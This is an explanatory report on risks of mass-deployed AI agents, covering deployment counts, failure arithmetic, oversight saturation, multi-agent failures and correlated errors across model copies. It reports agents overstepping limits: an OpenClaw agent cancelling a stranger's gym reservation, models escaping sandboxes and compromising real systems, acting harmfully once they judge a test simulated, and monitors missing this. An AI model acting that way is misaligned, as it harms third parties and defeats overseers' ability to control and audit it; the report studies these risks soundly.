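# Mass deployment of AI agents into markets, social systems and politics: the risks of high-volume rollout

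## What is an AI agent, and how many are in use?

An AI agent is a computer program, built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. In an agent, the model plans the next step, software performs it with a tool (such as a browser, a calendar or an email account), and the result goes back to the model as new text so that it can plan the step after that. Companies, consumers and governments are now deploying agents in large numbers. A single agent can make mistakes or obey the wrong person, and people worried about that well before 2026. Mass deployment adds problems that come from the agents' number, speed and similarity to one another. How serious those problems are today depends partly on where agents work and how many exist, which most published figures don't measure.

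Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study by Gradient Institute for the Australian government, treat the loop as the test: a system without one is not an agent. So a chatbot that drafts an email for its user to send does not qualify, while a program that reads the incoming message, writes the reply and sends it does. Self-driving cars and chess engines have loops too, but each does one job, whereas a language-model agent will attempt more or less whatever its user describes. (Verbs such as "plan" and "negotiate" describe what these programs produce. They are not a claim about minds.)

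### One task, step by step

Suppose a washing machine leaks, and its owner messages an agent asking for a repair this week. The model writes a short plan to identify the machine, find a repairer, check the calendar and book. It then requests a search of the owner's email for the receipt. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, runs the search and returns the machine's model number. The agent then looks for firms that service the brand, finds one with a free slot on Thursday morning, confirms that the owner is free then, and fills in the booking form. The site rejects the form because the warranty number is missing.

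An ordinary script would stop there, but the agent reads the error message, goes back to the receipt for the number, and submits the form again. When a confirmation page appears, it adds the appointment to the calendar. The owner may have set the harness to pause for approval before the agent commits any money. An agent with fewer such pauses has more autonomy.

The owner here is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. If the repair firm uses its own agent to answer booking requests, the two agents form a multi-agent system, which is any set of two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. Sharing a file or calendar is enough, even if the agents exchange no messages. If thousands of households and dozens of firms deal through one repair marketplace, all the agents active there, whoever runs them, are its agent population. Each household's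 agent has to work within that population, although no household chose its size or make-up.

A single design can run as many copies at once, which complicates counting. Reid and colleagues treat each running copy as a separate agent because it works from its own context (the text available to the model at that moment). On this count, a coding tool that splits a job among ten temporary helpers has created ten agents, which may be gone within minutes.

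### Where agents worked in 2026

The most useful picture of deployment comes from Reid and colleagues' consultations with people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that sell agents. These consultations provide informed testimony from mid-2026 rather than survey data, and the sample was small (the acknowledgements thank ten people). Unlike most surveys, though, they usefully distinguish between agents by what companies let them do.

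Inside companies, agents mostly help staff by writing code, researching questions and arranging schedules. Companies prefer to give agents work that a person can review or a program can test. This helps explain why coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are popular, because bad code tends to fail quickly and visibly. Software suppliers have also been adding agents to office suites, so employees with no technical background get one by default.

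Companies give customer-facing agents much less autonomy because they worry about their reputations and, in sectors such as finance, their regulators. Such an agent might turn submitted documents into structured records, or answer questions from an approved handbook and decline when the handbook has no answer. This caution makes the agents less flexible, but Reid and colleagues could not yet see what viable uses a highly autonomous customer-facing agent would have. Even most of the startups they knew of sold tightly limited agents.

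In both kinds of deployment, deliberately connected agents were rare. Companies had plenty of agents but had not connected them across departments, so there are few corporate examples of large connected groups to study. Agents were connected mainly in coding, where a lead agent hands parts of a job to temporary ones. Some customer-service systems pass a query from a general agent to a specialist, but they pass the whole context at once and often run only one agent at a time, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Deloitte, the consultancy, likewise judged that multi-agent technology could be far from mature in many organisations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI of some kind in 2025, but it describes agent use as still early.

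Agents can still interact without anybody connecting them. Two employees' AI assistants may edit the same document, or a customer's agent may use a service that a company built for people. Reid and colleagues warn that the company is then running part of a multi-agent system but wrongly believes the whole system is its own.

Those customers' agents are mostly products that people approve for themselves. The best known is OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published under another name in November 2025. Users install it on their own computers, connect it to a language model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and instruct it through a messaging app. It also acts without waiting for instructions. *The Lobster in the Machine*, from the United Nations University, describes a program that runs permanently in the background, activates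 at regular intervals, and can read files, send email, operate the browser and execute system commands while its user sleeps. According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, many people installed it on small desktop computers that they leave on around the clock. Osawa and Drew's *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* reported that volunteers were still managing the project and deciding whether to turn it from an experiment into something that companies could rely on.

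A company's risk department would have to approve software with that much access, but a consumer can just switch it on, and other people may be harmed. Willison (2026), a software developer's weblog, quotes a message from an OpenClaw agent whose user was fourth on a waiting list at an Australian gym. The agent had discovered that the booking site did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by successfully cancelling the reservation of the first person on the list, then told its user that they were now third. This is one anecdote, based on the agent's own account, but it did not require an unusual user or website.

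Meta released a similar product to the mass market on 8 September 2026. Its agent, Muse, is available to adults in the United States through an app or WhatsApp. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) adds that the agent suggests ideas unprompted. Each Muse agent runs on its own virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, which also stores the user's data.

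### What a deployer can and cannot reach

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. The deployer has less control in each successive setting.

Under singular governance, one organisation sets the goals and permissions of every agent in the system, holds the logs and can switch everything off. The agents can still make mistakes. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes a plain-text request to a booking agent. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Because the company owns both agents, it can replace the plain text with a form and have the booking agent stop at any empty field. The company has the authority to inspect and change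 every part of the system, although its staff may be unable to read everything at the pace the agents work.

Federated governance covers several organisations that deploy agents under shared rules, which they either agree among themselves or accept from an intermediary. The imaginary repair marketplace is an example. A repair firm on it can no longer inspect or configure the agents it deals with, see their logs, or test the whole system by itself. If its agent accepts a job at the wrong price, the firm needs the customer's cooperation, the marketplace's dispute procedure or a court to undo the commitment, and all of these move at human speed. The parties' interests also diverge, since the firm wants a higher price than the household does. In real cases so far, often only one side uses agents. The company Pactum, for example, runs agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits,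 but people still negotiate for the suppliers.

Open environments have no common rules. A deployer may not know whom the other agent works for, whether an attacker has taken it over, or whether it is an agent at all. Nobody has the authority to make every participant identify itself or to order all agents to shut down. The deployer controls only its own agent. It can restrict the agent to a few harmless actions, or let it act more freely but only with counterparties that have voluntarily adopted shared standards for identity and reputation. Reid and colleagues call the infrastructure for such standards largely immature and advise treating every counterparty as potentially hostile.

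An organisation's setting depends on where it chooses to deploy, not on how capable its model is. A small change in who can use a system can change the setting. A help desk is under federated governance if it serves logged-in customers who have accepted its terms, but in the open if it answers anyone who writes in.

### Counting agents

No census of AI agents exists, and the partial counts use similar terms for different things. A registered agent is an entry in a database. Entries are easy to create and remain after their owners lose interest, which is how Moltbook, a social network for agents, came to list about 1.5 million agents controlled by about 17,000 people. An installed agent is a copy of some software, which may never run. An active agent has done something within a stated period, and the publisher of the count decides which actions qualify.

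The public figure for OpenClaw is its number of downloads. The blog of MindStudio, a vendor, relays figures from Steinberger showing that weekly downloads rose from a low of around 835,000 in May 2026 to a peak of 4.7 million shortly afterwards. One person can download the program many times, and automated systems can download it too, so this more than fivefold rise is weak evidence of a change in the number of users.

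The figures for Muse, Meta's AI agent, are better. ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), a machine-written summary of a news report, gives over 500,000 users and two million prompts in the first week. That is about four prompts per user, which suggests people were trying it out. Some weeks later, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* drew on Meta's internal data to report that more than 3 million people gave the agent at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it "in some way". The total therefore varies by about a million depending on what counts as use. But the measurement is recent and has a stated threshold, and each user has roughly one agent, so it comes closer than most figures to a count of active agents. The threshold of one prompt a week is low, and the count doesn't distinguish an agent that works all night from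 one that answered a single question.

Figures for workplace use are much less reliable. Digital Applied (2026), an industry blog, reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, had 20 million paid seats by late April 2026. A seat is a licence that an employer bought, and its holder may never give the assistant a task. WotNot, which sells chatbots, repeats Microsoft's claim that the number of active agents in Microsoft's office software grew fifteenfold in a year, but gives no starting number. It also repeats that more than 230,000 organisations "have used" Microsoft's tool for building agents, which could include companies that built one agent and abandoned it.

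Surveys are no more reliable. Among those collected by Panto, LangChain found that 51% of respondents had agents in production, PwC found that 79% of companies were adopting them, and WRITER found that 97% of executives said their company had deployed them in the past year. All three firms sell agent software or advice, and each asked a different question. Given Stanford HAI's finding that agent use is at an early stage, it is most likely that many companies have tried an agent and far fewer depend on one.

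Counts of web requests do not show how many AI agents are in use. In June 2026 Matthew Prince, chief executive of the network company Cloudflare, announced that bots had overtaken people online. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) reported this as a milestone for AI agents, and Cloudflare's Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear wrote in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that "agent traffic" had crossed a historic threshold. Both are misreadings, because a bot is any automated program, including the search-engine indexers and scrapers that have been around for decades. The engineers in IBM's *The web’s top user?* make this objection, and one of them adds that a single request to a research agent can set off something like 20 searches.

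The published shares are also based on different sets of traffic. According to a separate guide from Digital Applied (2026), Cloudflare's June figure covers only requests for HTML, the code of web pages, while the security company Imperva also counts traffic from apps. Cloudflare's March figures, relayed by the third-party wiki sysdesign-wiki in *Agentic traffic share*, cover web requests of every type. Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, reports data from the company 51Degrees, and Cloudflare published a breakdown for 2025.

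| Share | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.6% | June 2026 | All bots, page requests only | Cloudflare, via IBM |
| 53% | 2025 | All automated web traffic, including apps | Imperva, via Digital Applied |
| 31% | March 2026 | All bots, all web requests | Cloudflare, via sysdesign-wiki |
| 13% | September 2026 | AI bots | 51Degrees, via Benjamin |
| About 10% | March 2026 | AI programs, including crawlers that gather training data | Cloudflare, via sysdesign-wiki |
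| 4.2% | 2025 | AI bots other than Google's main crawler, page requests only | Cloudflare |

Cloudflare was measuring different things in March and June, so bots did not nearly double their share between those months. Even the AI rows consist largely of crawlers. Among crawler requests that Cloudflare could sort by purpose in June 2026, Weiss and colleagues attribute 52% to AI training and over 36% to crawlers with mixed uses, which leaves less than 12% for everything else. The category closest to agents is "user action", which Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* uses for fetching pages as part of a task that a user directed. It grew more than fifteenfold during 2025 but remained only part of that year's 4.2%, and it presumably includes chatbots that look up a page to answer a question. The figures can also miss agents, since one that operates its user's own browser, as OpenClaw can, may pass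 for a person. A reasonable guess for 2026 is that agents make a few per cent of requests and that their share is rising fast.

There does not seem to be a public total of purchases made by AI agents. Mastercard, Visa and Stripe have all launched ways for agents to pay. Mastercard's, which reached Australia in January 2026, lets both the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made the purchase. The payment companies could presumably count such sales.

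The largest numbers in circulation are forecasts. VoxBooster cites one from the market-research firm IDC of more than a billion deployed agents in 2029, performing 217 billion actions a day. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) predicts that "soon, millions of AI agents" from different organisations will communicate, negotiate and transact with one another. By the autumn of 2026, Muse alone accounted for millions of agents, but no published count yet shows millions of agents dealing with each other.

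## What changes when agents are numerous?

A failure too rare to notice in one agent can happen thousands of times a day across millions of tasks, even if the agents never interact. No employer has enough people to check every task. Agents that interact can also fail jointly while each works as designed. Firms, markets and bureaucracies have long coped with versions of both problems, and some of their remedies carry over to agents.

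### Copies, speed and price

Training a leading model is very expensive, but copying it is cheap. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that the training cost can be spread over millions of running copies. A firm that wants a thousand more clerks has to find and train a thousand different people, but to add a thousand agents it needs only computing time, and all of them are copies of the same model.

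Each attempt at a task is cheap too. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists the price of Opus 5.5 as $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written (a token is a word or part of one). An agent that read 5,000 tokens and wrote 1,000 to submit a request would spend four cents, so even if only one request in a thousand succeeded, each success would cost $40. A person paid $20 an hour who spent five minutes per request would cost about $1,700 per success. Low prices therefore make many tedious things worth trying, such as asking every repair firm in a city for a quote, or contesting every parking fine regardless of merit.

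Agents also work quickly and can run around the clock. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), one early tester completed a 680,000-line code migration in less than a day, which would have taken an engineering team weeks. Vendors pick their best examples, but this one gives an idea of how much work an agent can do, correctly or not, before anyone checks it. An agent that runs all year works 8,760 hours, roughly five times as many as a full-time employee.

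### The arithmetic of rare failures

Let p be the chance that an agent fails at one task, and n the number of tasks. The expected number of failures is np. If the tasks are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an agent fails at 1 in 10,000 tasks and does ten tasks a day, it will go nearly three years between failures on average, and its owner may well think it never fails. At the same failure rate, one failure is expected over 10,000 tasks, and the chance of at least one is 63%. Over ten million tasks, about 1,000 failures are expected, and having none is practically impossible. If copies of one model tend to fail together, the average number of failures stays the same, but there are more days with few failures and some days with very many.

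Developers face the reverse problem of inferring p from test results. If 10,000 independent test runs show no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that result would have a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. In general, the bound after n runs without a failure is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. At ten million tasks a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 means 3,000 failures a day.

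This is an upper limit. The true rate could be zero, but the test cannot distinguish zero from 3,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need about 30 million test runs without a failure, as many tasks as the deployed agents would do in three days.

Actual audits can be much smaller. Franzen puts Anthropic's automated behavioural audit at roughly 2,000 scenarios. If each scenario ran once and none produced a failure, the ceiling on the failure rate would be 15 in 10,000, or up to 15,000 failures a day at the same volume. That ceiling is probably too high for everyday tasks, since auditors deliberately choose difficult scenarios.

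Anthropic's tests of its Claude models' hacking skills produced a rare failure. TechSpot reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six, or one in 23,501, in which a model reached the open internet and compromised the systems of real organisations. A random sample of 10,000 of those runs would have included none of the six about two times in three.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

In September 2026, Mills reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included getting around restrictions and leaving test environments without permission. Mills's unnamed sources expected the number of incidents to grow.

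The number is less surprising given that, by the same account, the companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. It also includes very different events. Some occurred in tests where staff were trying to make the models misbehave, some are attempts that failed, and most are not known to have caused any real-world harm. At the other extreme, a large group of OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face.

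Mills gives a rate for only one model, Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox, an isolated test environment, in 1.5% of test runs. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial experiments, with tasks the model could not solve any other way. It would therefore be wrong to estimate escape attempts in ordinary daily use by multiplying 1.5% by the number of tasks people give the model.

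The 1.5% rate doesn't explain the headline total either. At that rate, 300,000 runs would produce 4,500 incidents, and 20,000 incidents would take more than 1.3 million runs. Either the companies run far more tests than "hundreds of thousands" suggests, or other behaviours and models make up much of the count. Without the number of runs and a definition of an incident, the total is better evidence of how much the companies have to investigate than of how dangerous their models are.

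Serious cases seem to be far rarer. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of individual runs, and found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search did not cover tests by outside bodies such as the UK government's. A finding of "no known harm" also depends on how thoroughly someone has looked. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI rated two of the newly disclosed incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

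### What tests before release can miss

The 3-in-10,000 ceiling assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of the real ones. If they aren't, more test runs will not help much, because p depends on the situation as well as the model.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that resembled its own earlier incidents and could not be solved within the permitted bounds. The rate of unsanctioned actions there was much higher.

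| Model | Situation | Share of runs with the unwanted action | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several Claude models | Hacking tests with possible internet access | 0.004% (6 of 141,006) | TechSpot |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Tasks solvable only by escaping the sandbox | 1.5% | Mills |
| Claude Mythos 5 | UK exercise with internet access | 21% (9 of 43) | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | Simulated exercise with no permitted solution | About 30% | Anthropic |
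| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated exercise with no permitted solution | About 80% | Anthropic |

The rows show that a developer can infer little about one set-up from the failure rate in another. They don't rank the models, because the rows cover different actions.

Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company says it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one, and thinks that other gaps probably remain. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

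Another weakness of simulated tests is that models can recognize them. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Nobody knows how often they would act harmfully in an environment they believed was real.

A single good run can also mislead. In one of the original incidents, an internal research model attacked outside systems, then recognised that they were real and stopped. Anthropic reran the model from points partway through the transcript, and in most of the reruns it carried on attacking. Someone who saw only the original run might conclude that the model reliably stops when it recognises that systems are real. Across a thousand copies, a few hundred might stop and the rest would carry on attacking.

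All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises run without the safeguards that protect released models. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. So the percentages are almost useless for predicting how often an agent that books washing-machine repairs will fail. But that agent's failure rate is also hard to predict in a situation that nobody thought to test.

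### More actions than people can read

If tests cannot rule out failures, people might catch them by reviewing the agents' actions afterwards. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check one action and so can check 960 in an eight-hour day. Checking ten million actions a day would take more than 10,000 reviewers. Checking a random 1% sample would take only about 100. If 3,000 of the ten million actions were failures, the sample would contain about 30 of them, enough to estimate the failure rate fairly well, but the other 2,970 or so would go undetected.

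Software can choose which actions the reviewers see, but this helps less than one might expect. If a filter flagged every real failure and wrongly flagged only 1% of the good actions, the reviewers would receive 3,000 real failures and about 100,000 false alarms each day. They would have to stay alert for the real failures while about 97% of what they read was false alarms.

Oversight saturates when actions that need review arrive faster than people can review them. The deployer must then slow the agents down or let some actions through unreviewed. Reid and colleagues list saturation among the failures that can affect a whole system of agents. They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, which found that agent failures pose distinctive risks because people have fewer chances to intervene.

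Anthropic's own investigation also involved more transcripts than people could read. An automatic scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, reduced the 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million. At one minute each, a person would need about 85 working years to read those, so the company gave the job to Claude. An earlier, quicker automated search had missed a set of transcripts containing an incident from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August.

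Automated reviewers are necessary at this volume, and some of them work well. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably catch the behaviours in question. But it also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had wrongly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor repeated the mistake, so it provided little independent check.

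### Failures that no single agent makes

Rare failures and overloaded reviewers would be problems even if every agent worked alone. Hammond and colleagues study the risks that come from agents interacting, leaving out any that could arise in much the same way with a single system. They sort failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when a company's chatbot and its booking agent book a customer's flight from the wrong airport. Conflict is when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. For example, two households' agents might keep outbidding each other for a Thursday repair when one household would have been happy with Friday. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as the agents of competing repair firms all keeping their prices high.

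Hammond and colleagues then list seven risk factors, conditions that can lead to any of these failures. The table condenses their descriptions and applies each factor to the imaginary repair marketplace.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to deception, conflict or miscoordination | A firm's agent takes a job knowing that the part is out of stock |
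| Network effects | A small change in some agents or their connections alters the whole group's behaviour | One agent misreads a price and hundreds of others copy it |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours undesirable behaviour | Households switch to agents that exaggerate emergencies, because those get earlier slots |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | Two firms' agents undercut each other until both lose money on every job |
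| Commitment and trust | Parties that cannot make credible promises miss good deals | A firm refuses all advance bookings because too many agents cancel |
| Emergent agency | Harmless parts combine into something with new abilities or goals | Agents that each know one detail of a family's routine can jointly work out when the house is empty |
| Multi-agent security | Large numbers of agents open new routes of attack | One party runs 500 fake customers to fill a rival's calendar |

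The factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete. The list also doesn't show how often any of the factors occurs. They wrote in February 2025, when groups of advanced agents were rare outside tightly controlled settings, and much of their evidence comes from experiments and older technologies.

They also observe that developers test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. Such tests can miss problems that arise even when every agent works as intended. Suppose a household's agent reserves a slot with each of three repair firms, compares them for an hour, keeps the best and releases the other two. Tested alone, it would pass. But if 100 of these agents use a marketplace with 150 free slots, the first 50 reserve all 150, and the other 50 tell their owners that no repairs are available, although 100 slots will soon be released. Repeating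 the test would never reveal this problem, because each agent behaves just as it did when tested alone.

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the Fraunhofer FOKUS research institute, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out that a system of well-behaved agents does not always behave well. They add that a flawed agent may do no damage in a system that absorbs its mistakes. Their definition of an agent includes people and organisations. Under that definition, a proper test of the marketplace would also need to include the repairers and their customers.

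Hammond and colleagues give three reasons why safe agents can form an unsafe group. Agents that faithfully serve their principals will still clash if the principals' interests conflict. A group may acquire dangerous abilities that none of its members has. And errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound. If 20 agents pass a message along a chain and each copies it correctly 99% of the time, it arrives intact only about 82% of the time.

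Testing every combination of agents is impractical. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, before counting larger groups, and a deployer usually has no access to other people's agents. Hammond and colleagues recommend open-ended simulations of many agents, and studies of how well these simulations match real deployments. Without those studies, good results in simulation, like good results in single-agent tests, don't establish that agents will behave well together in deployment.

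### Haven't organisations solved this already?

A sceptic can accept all the arithmetic and still doubt that large numbers of agents create a new problem. People make mistakes far more often than three times in 10,000, yet banks and postal services handle millions of tasks a day without proving that each employee is reliable. They limit what one person may approve, require a second signature on large payments, audit a sample, and compensate customers when something goes wrong. Firms in a market can also do useful work even when they want to drive one another out of business. If a typical failure is a wrong appointment that the customer can cancel, 3,000 failures in ten million tasks is an excellent record.

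Much of this is right. Hammond and colleagues write that their risk factors are not specific to AI, and they look to financial regulation for lessons. A spending limit works as well on an agent as on a clerk. Anthropic believes that a basic precaution, cutting the test environments off from the internet as intended, would have prevented the four incidents that were the worst of its cases.

In some respects agents are easier to manage than employees. Their software can record every step, and investigators can restart an agent from the moment before a mistake, change the evidence it was given and see what it does, which is impossible with a person. Retraining or replacing a model can also improve every copy at once, whereas a firm has to retrain its staff one by one.

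Deploying many agents differs from hiring many people because organisations rely partly on checks that nobody designed. A firm that hires a thousand clerks usually hires more managers too, and the clerks notice when a colleague does something odd. Deploying a thousand more copies of an agent adds no managers. A clerk who misreads a rule may decide 50 cases wrongly before a colleague objects, while agents could decide 50,000 in the same time. Other clerks probably won't misread the rule in the same way, but copies of one model may all do so.

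Effort also restrains people. Most don't send a thousand hopeless requests, because it would take them weeks, and institutions have implicitly relied on that. Fear of dismissal or prosecution restrains employees too, but it can affect an agent's behaviour only through whoever deployed it. Outside a single organisation, as on the repair marketplace, no manager has authority over all the agents.

The comparison is therefore most reassuring for agents that work inside one organisation and take limited actions that are easy to undo, and much less so for agents that deal with strangers at high speed and make irreversible commitments. A deployer can restore some of the limits, for instance by capping how many actions its agents take in an hour, but it then gives up part of the speed and low cost that made the agents attractive.

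## Do agents built on the same model fail together?

Agents built on the same model largely do fail together. In tests so far, copies of one model mostly get the same questions wrong, so ten copies provide little more independent judgement than one. Different models share fewer mistakes, but still a good many. How much this matters depends on what the agents are doing and on whether people or a mixture of models would have made more varied mistakes.

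Researchers call dependence on one model, or on a few similar ones, monoculture. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Both firms may sensibly choose the algorithm but hire worse people, on average, than if both had used recruiters.

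Suppose two firms each hire one person in turn from three applicants, one outstanding and two ordinary. A recruiter ranks the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. An algorithm does better, with 65%, 20% and 15%. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two and miss the outstanding applicant 15% of the time. If both use recruiters, the first firm misses that applicant 40% of the time. When that happens, the second firm's recruiter makes a fresh judgement and misses the applicant only 30% of the time, so both firms miss the applicant 12% of the time. The small loss from sharing the algorithm, 3 percentage points, comes entirely from giving up the second opinion. Each firm still does better for itself with the algorithm, whatever the other does.

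### Why adding agents stops helping

Suppose N agents each estimate the fair price of a repair, and a marketplace averages their estimates. Assume each agent's error is zero on average and has variance s² (the average squared error). Let r be the average correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of s² each, and N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents with an average covariance of r s². So:

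Variance of the average error = [N s² + N(N − 1) r s²] / N² = (1 − r)s²/N + r s²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not contain N. Adding agents also adds pairs of agents, and the number of pairs grows about as fast as the N² that divides it. Each agent's error can also be split into a part that all the agents share and a part of its own. Averaging cancels the agents' own parts, because some are too high and others too low, but it leaves the shared part unchanged.

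If a typical error is $20 and r is 0.5, the average of ten estimates has a typical error of about $14.80. A million estimates only bring it down to $14.14, whereas a million independent ones would bring it down to two cents. (If every agent also overestimates by $5 on every job, averaging leaves that in place too, and the formula doesn't count it.)

The effective number of agents is how many fully independent agents would give the same benefit. The average of K independent agents has variance s²/K. Setting this equal to the result above and solving for K gives:

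Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

As N grows, this approaches 1/r. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the variance behind this formula to work on correlated voters from 1989 and 1992.

| Mean correlation r | Ten agents count as | A million agents count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.396 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
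| 0.679 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row may matter most for mass deployment. A correlation of 0.01 has little effect with ten agents, but it makes a million agents equivalent to about a hundred independent ones.

Most agents do separate jobs, and nobody averages their answers. Correlation matters for these agents because it bunches failures together. If 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, there are 100 failures a day on average. The standard deviation is about 10 if the failures are independent, but about 315 if the correlation between failures (r) is 0.1. A repair firm could cope with 90 to 110 wrong bookings a day much more easily than with hardly any for weeks and then a couple of thousand in one morning.

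### Ten agents that count as 1.4

The correlations of 0.679 and 0.396 come from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026). In a prediction market, participants bet on which answer is right, and the price serves as the group's estimate. The researchers gave ten agents $100 each and had them bet in turn on two-answer questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. All ten agents ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

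Begin and colleagues also ran four small models separately and compared which questions each run got wrong. Errors in two runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.679, ranging from 0.588 for Llama to 0.833 for Mistral. For runs of different models, the average was 0.396. By the formula, ten agents count as about 1.4 independent agents if they share a model and about 2.2 if each runs a different one.

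The ten-agent market answered 67.6% of questions correctly (±5.2 points), while a single agent answered 70.2% (±1.7 points). These margins of error overlap, so the gap is weak evidence that the market did worse. The results much more strongly suggest that ten agents were no better than one, especially since markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents all scored between 66% and 70%.

Copies of a model err together even though each samples its answers at random. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* attributes this to some questions being much harder for the model than others. If a model has a 95% chance of failing one question and a 5% chance of failing another, nearly all its copies will fail the first and pass the second, without any contact between them. So r depends on both the model and the set of tasks. It is probably high on TruthfulQA, which concentrates on questions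 with a popular wrong answer that models may have learned in training.

Other tasks give very different results. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports tests of 30 copies of one small model, using a related measure based on how varied their answers were. When each copy revised its answers alone, the 30 counted as about 6 on school maths problems but only 1.2 on general knowledge. Debate made the copies more alike, reducing the maths figure to 1.8. On graduate-level science questions, all 30 agreed on a wrong answer 48% of the time after debating and 35% of the time when they worked alone.

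Part of the similarity seems to come from preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and adjust it to favour the one that people or another model liked better. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 from before and after this training. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the large one. The large version's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so a developer who skipped this training to keep the copies varied would have a less accurate model.

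### More capable models, more similar trades

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studies trading decisions instead of quiz answers. It splits each trade into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and pushes the price towards that value. The other part may respond to trends, news or habit. If this second part is independent across agents, it cancels out in a large market. If it has correlation r between agents, it leaves the same floor of r s² as before, however many agents trade.

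The researchers gave seven models 64 scenarios with different price gaps, recent trends, volatility and analysts' views. They ran each scenario five times per model and averaged the trades. They then removed the part that the price gap could explain and correlated what was left for all 21 pairs of models. The correlation rose with the pair's average capability, on both general measures they tried. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Adding more models could not reduce the variance of their average trade below a floor of about half a single model's variance (0.010 against 0.021), so any number of such models would count as at most about two independent ones.

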